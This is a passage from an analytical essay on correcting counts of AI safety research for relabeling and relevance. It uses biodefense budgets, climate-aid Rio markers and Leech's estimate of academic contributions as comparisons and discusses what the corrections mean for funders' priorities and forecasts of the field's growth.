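If each paper takes half a person-year, the later year has between 30 and 100 FTEs of catastrophic-risk work.

The weight cancels out of the growth rate only because it is the same in both years. If the right weight were 0.5 for the earlier papers and 0.25 for the later ones, catastrophic-risk work in the low case would rise from 50 to 60, or 20%. The weight could fall like this if most newcomers worked on ordinary product harms.

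The example also assumes that no relabeled paper bears on catastrophe. If some do, the total should include them and the similar papers that the same groups wrote in the earlier year under another label. If all 140 relabeled papers in the low case were included, along with 140 such predecessors, the count before weighting would grow from 240 to 380, or 1.6-fold, instead of from 100 to 240.

### Five corrections

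| Correction | What it removes | Has anyone done it for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Apply one definition to every year | Scope change | Yes, for conference papers and, roughly, for staff |
| Compare authors' work before and after 2023 | Relabeling | Only for a few individuals |
| Classify papers with the motivation hidden | Papers that qualify only because of their framing | No, this is only a possible design |
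| Have several raters assign relevance weights | Work with little bearing on catastrophe | In part |
| Count only work with ties to dedicated organisations | Work without a known tie | Yes, for papers at three conferences |

One way to correct a count is to apply the same definition of safety to every year, as Silva and the three-conference tally did. Putting the safety headcount on a single list cut its growth from about 175% to 58%. But a fixed definition still dates from a particular year. Silva adapted the list of safety subfields from research agendas published in 2025, and that list has no separate entry for safe exploration, one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda. A count using these rules may therefore miss some safety work from the early years. Comparing it with a count that uses rules based on the 2016 agenda would give an idea of how much this matters.

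The before-and-after comparison proposed for robustness researchers would work for the whole field, and a random sample would keep the labour manageable. If readers compared 200 randomly chosen safety papers with their authors' earlier work and judged 60 to be relabeled, the estimated share of relabeled papers in the whole count would be 30%, give or take about six percentage points.

New doctoral students are a problem for this method because they have no earlier papers. A student may look like a new entrant when her supervisor has handed her an old project, so the comparison should include the supervisor's earlier papers too. Researchers also change topics for reasons unrelated to safety, so the comparison needs a second set of researchers who never adopted the label, to measure how much work typically changes over the same years.

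Silva and the tally relied on titles and abstracts. A stricter test would be to remove the title, introduction and any other statement of purpose from each paper, then have a reader or language model classify it by its method and results alone. Papers that count as safety only when their stated purpose is visible may be relabeled work.

Judging papers without their stated motivation seems feasible. In one informal trial, a reader spent about two hours on academic papers and websites and could summarise the work quite quickly, but had trouble working out the motivation. However, this method would wrongly reject some papers whose purpose matters, such as OpenAI's early experiments on summaries. Technical terms can also reveal the motivation, since a method section that calls wrong answers "deception" still contains the framing.

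One way to correct a count is to weight each paper by its relevance to safety. Silva had a language model rate how central safety was to each paper, but a second model that rated a sample agreed with it only moderately. The tally's compilers scored centrality on a seven-point scale. They also wanted to score relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged it poorly and that even people's judgments could be contradictory.

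Suppose three raters give a paper on a general interpretability tool weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. If they disagreed in the same way about all 1,000 papers in a count, their totals would be 100, 300 and 800, and reporting only the average of 400 would conceal the dispute. Written examples of what deserves 0, 0.5 or 1 would reduce careless disagreement, but raters could still disagree about whether understanding a model makes it safer, so researchers should publish each rater's total separately. Measures of agreement also can't detect a mistaken view that all the raters share.

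The tally includes 150 papers from 2026 with a known tie to a specialist organisation or funder. Some of these may be about ordinary product quality, so 150 is not strictly a lower bound on catastrophic-risk work. Weighting each paper by its relevance to catastrophic risk would help. With an average weight of 0.5, the count would fall to 75.

The result also depends on how generously the compilers assign credit. Mila, a large AI research institute in Montreal, ranks second among organisations that led safety papers, with 46, but its members only co-wrote or mentored some of those. The compilers credited a company with leading a paper only if its own staff led it.

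### Dedicated and multi-purpose budgets

Researchers who track American spending on biological threats separate programmes with a single purpose from those with several. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) does this for the federal civilian biodefense budget, which covers preparation for a deliberate biological attack. Of the $6.69 billion proposed for 2014, only $835 million (12%) was for programmes devoted entirely to biodefense, such as BioWatch, a system for detecting biological agents early. The other 88% was for programmes that also had other goals, such as one that helps hospitals cope with a surge of patients from any cause.

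Sell and Watson counted a programme as multi-purpose only if it had at least one major element specifically about biodefense, and they left out general disaster programmes whose descriptions didn't mention biodefense. Their split gives a minimum and a maximum but no estimate in between. If a quarter of the multi-purpose money served biodefense, for example, the total would be about $2.3 billion.

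Even the figure for dedicated biodefense spending can mislead. It rose from $615 million in 2008 to $2.78 billion in 2009, then fell to $435 million in 2010. Most of the jump came from a $2.2 billion allocation to Project BioShield, a fund for medical countermeasures, which agencies could spend over five years. Some agencies also merged biodefense programmes into larger budget lines, which made spending look higher than it was.

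The series later widened from biodefense to "health security", which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear threats as well as pandemics. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) gives a total of $13.6 billion across nearly 200 programmes, with 56% for multiple hazards and general preparedness. Because of the change in scope, a chart that joined this figure to the $6.69 billion for 2014 would show spending doubling in five years. Under the wider definition, however, funding had fallen by roughly $1 billion since 2010, according to the center's *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs*.

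For AI safety, the British institute's £27 million Alignment Project would count as dedicated. The EU AI Office would be multi-purpose, because it has a safety unit alongside units for innovation and regulation. The National Science Foundation's safety programme would probably fall outside both groups, since none of the 11 projects in its first round was mainly about preventing catastrophe. Budget documents are often detailed enough for this kind of sorting, which takes less work than reading every paper or grant proposal.

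### Rereading climate aid

Research on climate aid gives a better idea of what happens when outsiders check a label against the work. In 1998 the Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments within the OECD, introduced "Rio markers" for aid projects. Donors score a project 2 if climate is its principal objective, 1 if it is a significant objective and 0 if it is neither. No outside body systematically checks the scores.

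Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, searched the descriptions of 636,962 projects for climate keywords and checked the results by hand. Donors had marked 10,414 of the projects as climate-related, including a Belgian project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Of the marked projects, 4,321 were relevant, 2,867 had descriptions too vague to judge, and 3,226 clearly had nothing to do with climate change.

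Politics seems to explain some of the errors. In most of their models, a one-point rise in the percentage of parliamentary seats held by green parties was associated with a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the share of projects marked, regardless of content. That is a small effect, though only 1.6% of all projects had the marker. Confusion probably mattered too. The marker officially covered only *mitigation* (limiting greenhouse gases), but donors also used it for *adaptation* (coping with the effects of climate change). Relabeling in AI safety could likewise come from both incentives and honest uncertainty about the definition.

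A separate adaptation marker followed in 2010. For *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (2017), Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues read the titles and descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had given this marker for 2012.

| | Donors' marking | After rereading |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation is the principal objective | 1,393 projects | 874 projects |
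| Adaptation is a significant objective | 3,807 projects | 443 projects |
| No explicit adaptation objective | none | 3,444 projects |
| Too little information | none | 439 projects |
| Total money for adaptation | $10.1 billion | $2.35 billion |

Many of the rejected projects were other kinds of environmental work. Earlier studies that relied mainly on keywords had also found that 60% to 70% of marked projects should not have been marked.

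Most donors scale down the money for projects where adaptation is only a significant objective, using a relevance weight that varies from 0 to 100% between countries. If every donor used a weight of 0, about $2.7 billion of the $10.1 billion would remain. Rereading gives a possible range of $1.2 billion to $2.35 billion. No choice of weight could have made up for the wrong markings, because even the lowest total from the donors' own markings is higher than the highest total after rereading.

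The rereading may have been too strict. Weikmans and colleagues had only short descriptions to work from and resources for only one round of coding, and the donors' staff may have known more about the projects. But the $2.35 billion includes the full cost of projects in which adaptation was only one component.

A similar study of AI safety would start with every grant a funder classes as safety. Two independent readers would sort each grant into the same four groups, using the full proposal where possible. Weikmans and colleagues want the recipient country and an international committee to confirm each donor's claim. For a safety grant, the funded researchers and an outside panel could confirm the funder's classification.

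### Useful work without the label

Rereading only the labeled work can lower a total but not raise it. Michaelowa and Michaelowa also checked the unmarked projects and found 12,238 with some relation to climate change. Adding these to the relevant marked projects gives 16,559, far more than the 10,414 that donors had marked. But most of the additional projects concerned adaptation, which the marker didn't officially cover. For mitigation alone, the corrected total is 6,052, far below the donors' figure. Whether donors marked too many projects or too few therefore depends on whether adaptation counts.

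Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that common estimates of AI safety work left out a great deal of useful academic research. He started from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and used this formula for the share of their work that is relevant to controlling very advanced systems:

$$SR = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

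- $C$ is the share of AI work that is about capabilities.
- $S$ is the share that is about short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
- $CS$ is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- $SL$ is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

Robustness is one example of the overlap, because a system that noise can reliably break is both less capable and less safe.

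If $C$ is 80%, $S$ is 5%, $CS$ is 10% and $SL$ is 20% (all invented values), the relevant share is 0.016 + 0.010, or 2.6%. Of 90,000 academics, that is 2,340 people. Leech also assumed that adjacent academic work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which would reduce the 2,340 to the equivalent of 468 dedicated researchers. His own model used ranges for these values, and he warned readers not to trust the averages it produced. He concluded only that academics probably contributed at least as much as the dedicated community, to within an order of magnitude.

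Commenters mostly disputed the 80% discount. One thought that working on a relevant topic without having existential risk in mind might make the work only 10% less useful, but would not have been surprised by 98%. In the invented example, those discounts give 2,106 and 47 equivalent researchers. Another commenter guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work by value. If there were 100 dedicated researchers, everyone else would contribute the equivalent of 43, which implies a discount of about 98%.

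Leech listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. But he also named two ideas from the dedicated community in 2019 alone that he considered more significant, and a commenter found this hard to reconcile with his estimate. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones he happened to know. He later commented that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems reasonable, because the formula shows what someone would have to estimate, even though nobody has good values to put into it.

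Research inside companies may add to the unlabeled total. A commenter who was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics described building extra models to catch unusual or badly positioned images. This is work on distribution shift, but it might never appear in a paper, let alone one about AI safety. It would probably get a low relevance weight for catastrophic risk.

The simplest way to look for unlabeled work is to read a random sample of the papers that a count excluded. The three-conference tally excluded about 53,500. If 1% of those deserved full weight, they would add 535 papers, almost a quarter as many as the 2,328 it included. A sample of 500 would contain only about five such papers, so a precise estimate would require reading thousands.

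### What changes after the correction

Extra work usually achieves more on a neglected problem. If every doubling of effort brings the same benefit, one more paper's worth of work in the invented example would do about eight times as much good in a field of 60 as in a field of 500, and two and a half times as much in a field of 200. A funder who believed the published count of 500 would therefore underestimate the value of a new grant, even if the high estimate of 200 were correct.

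A comparison of AI with other causes must correct the count for each cause in the same way. One commenter on Leech's post pointed out that most problems get help from people who aren't trying to solve them, so unlabeled work should lower AI's priority only if AI gets more of this help than other causes. Another observed that it would be odd to call animal welfare well covered because many academics study animals. Leech doubted that his estimate changed AI safety's priority, since the field was still tiny compared with capabilities research.

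A corrected total can also hide topics that few or no people work on. If preventing a disaster requires both robust systems and systems with the right goals, a thousand extra robustness researchers can't make up for having nobody working on goals. Separate totals for each topic would reveal such gaps.

Forecasts depend even more on the source of the growth. If the count in the example took three years to rise from 100 to 500, another three years at the same rate would bring it to 2,500. Applying the low case's weight of 0.25 would give a forecast equivalent to 625 papers on catastrophic risk. But the corrected count grew only 2.4-fold, from 25 to 60, and at that rate it would reach 144, so the forecast would be more than four times too high. In the high case, the forecast would be 1,250 instead of 800.

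Relabeling also stops once every group that could plausibly use the label has adopted it. The published count might then level off while real safety work continued to grow. The count could even fall if "safety" became less popular as a label, as it has among government institutes.

If redirection accounts for most of the growth, past growth needs no such reduction, provided that the researchers moved to problems relevant to catastrophe. The trend could still slow as fewer people remain who are willing to switch. Myers found that the effects of targeted medical grants fade after four to five years, which suggests that the trend could also reverse if researchers who switched return to their old subjects.

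The difference between new and relabeled work matters to individuals as well as funders. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* suggests that a PhD in the field might become less worthwhile because academic-style safety research will be less neglected. That is a good reason for a prospective student to choose another path if the newcomers are doing the work she had in mind, but if they have mostly relabeled their existing research, that work still needs people.
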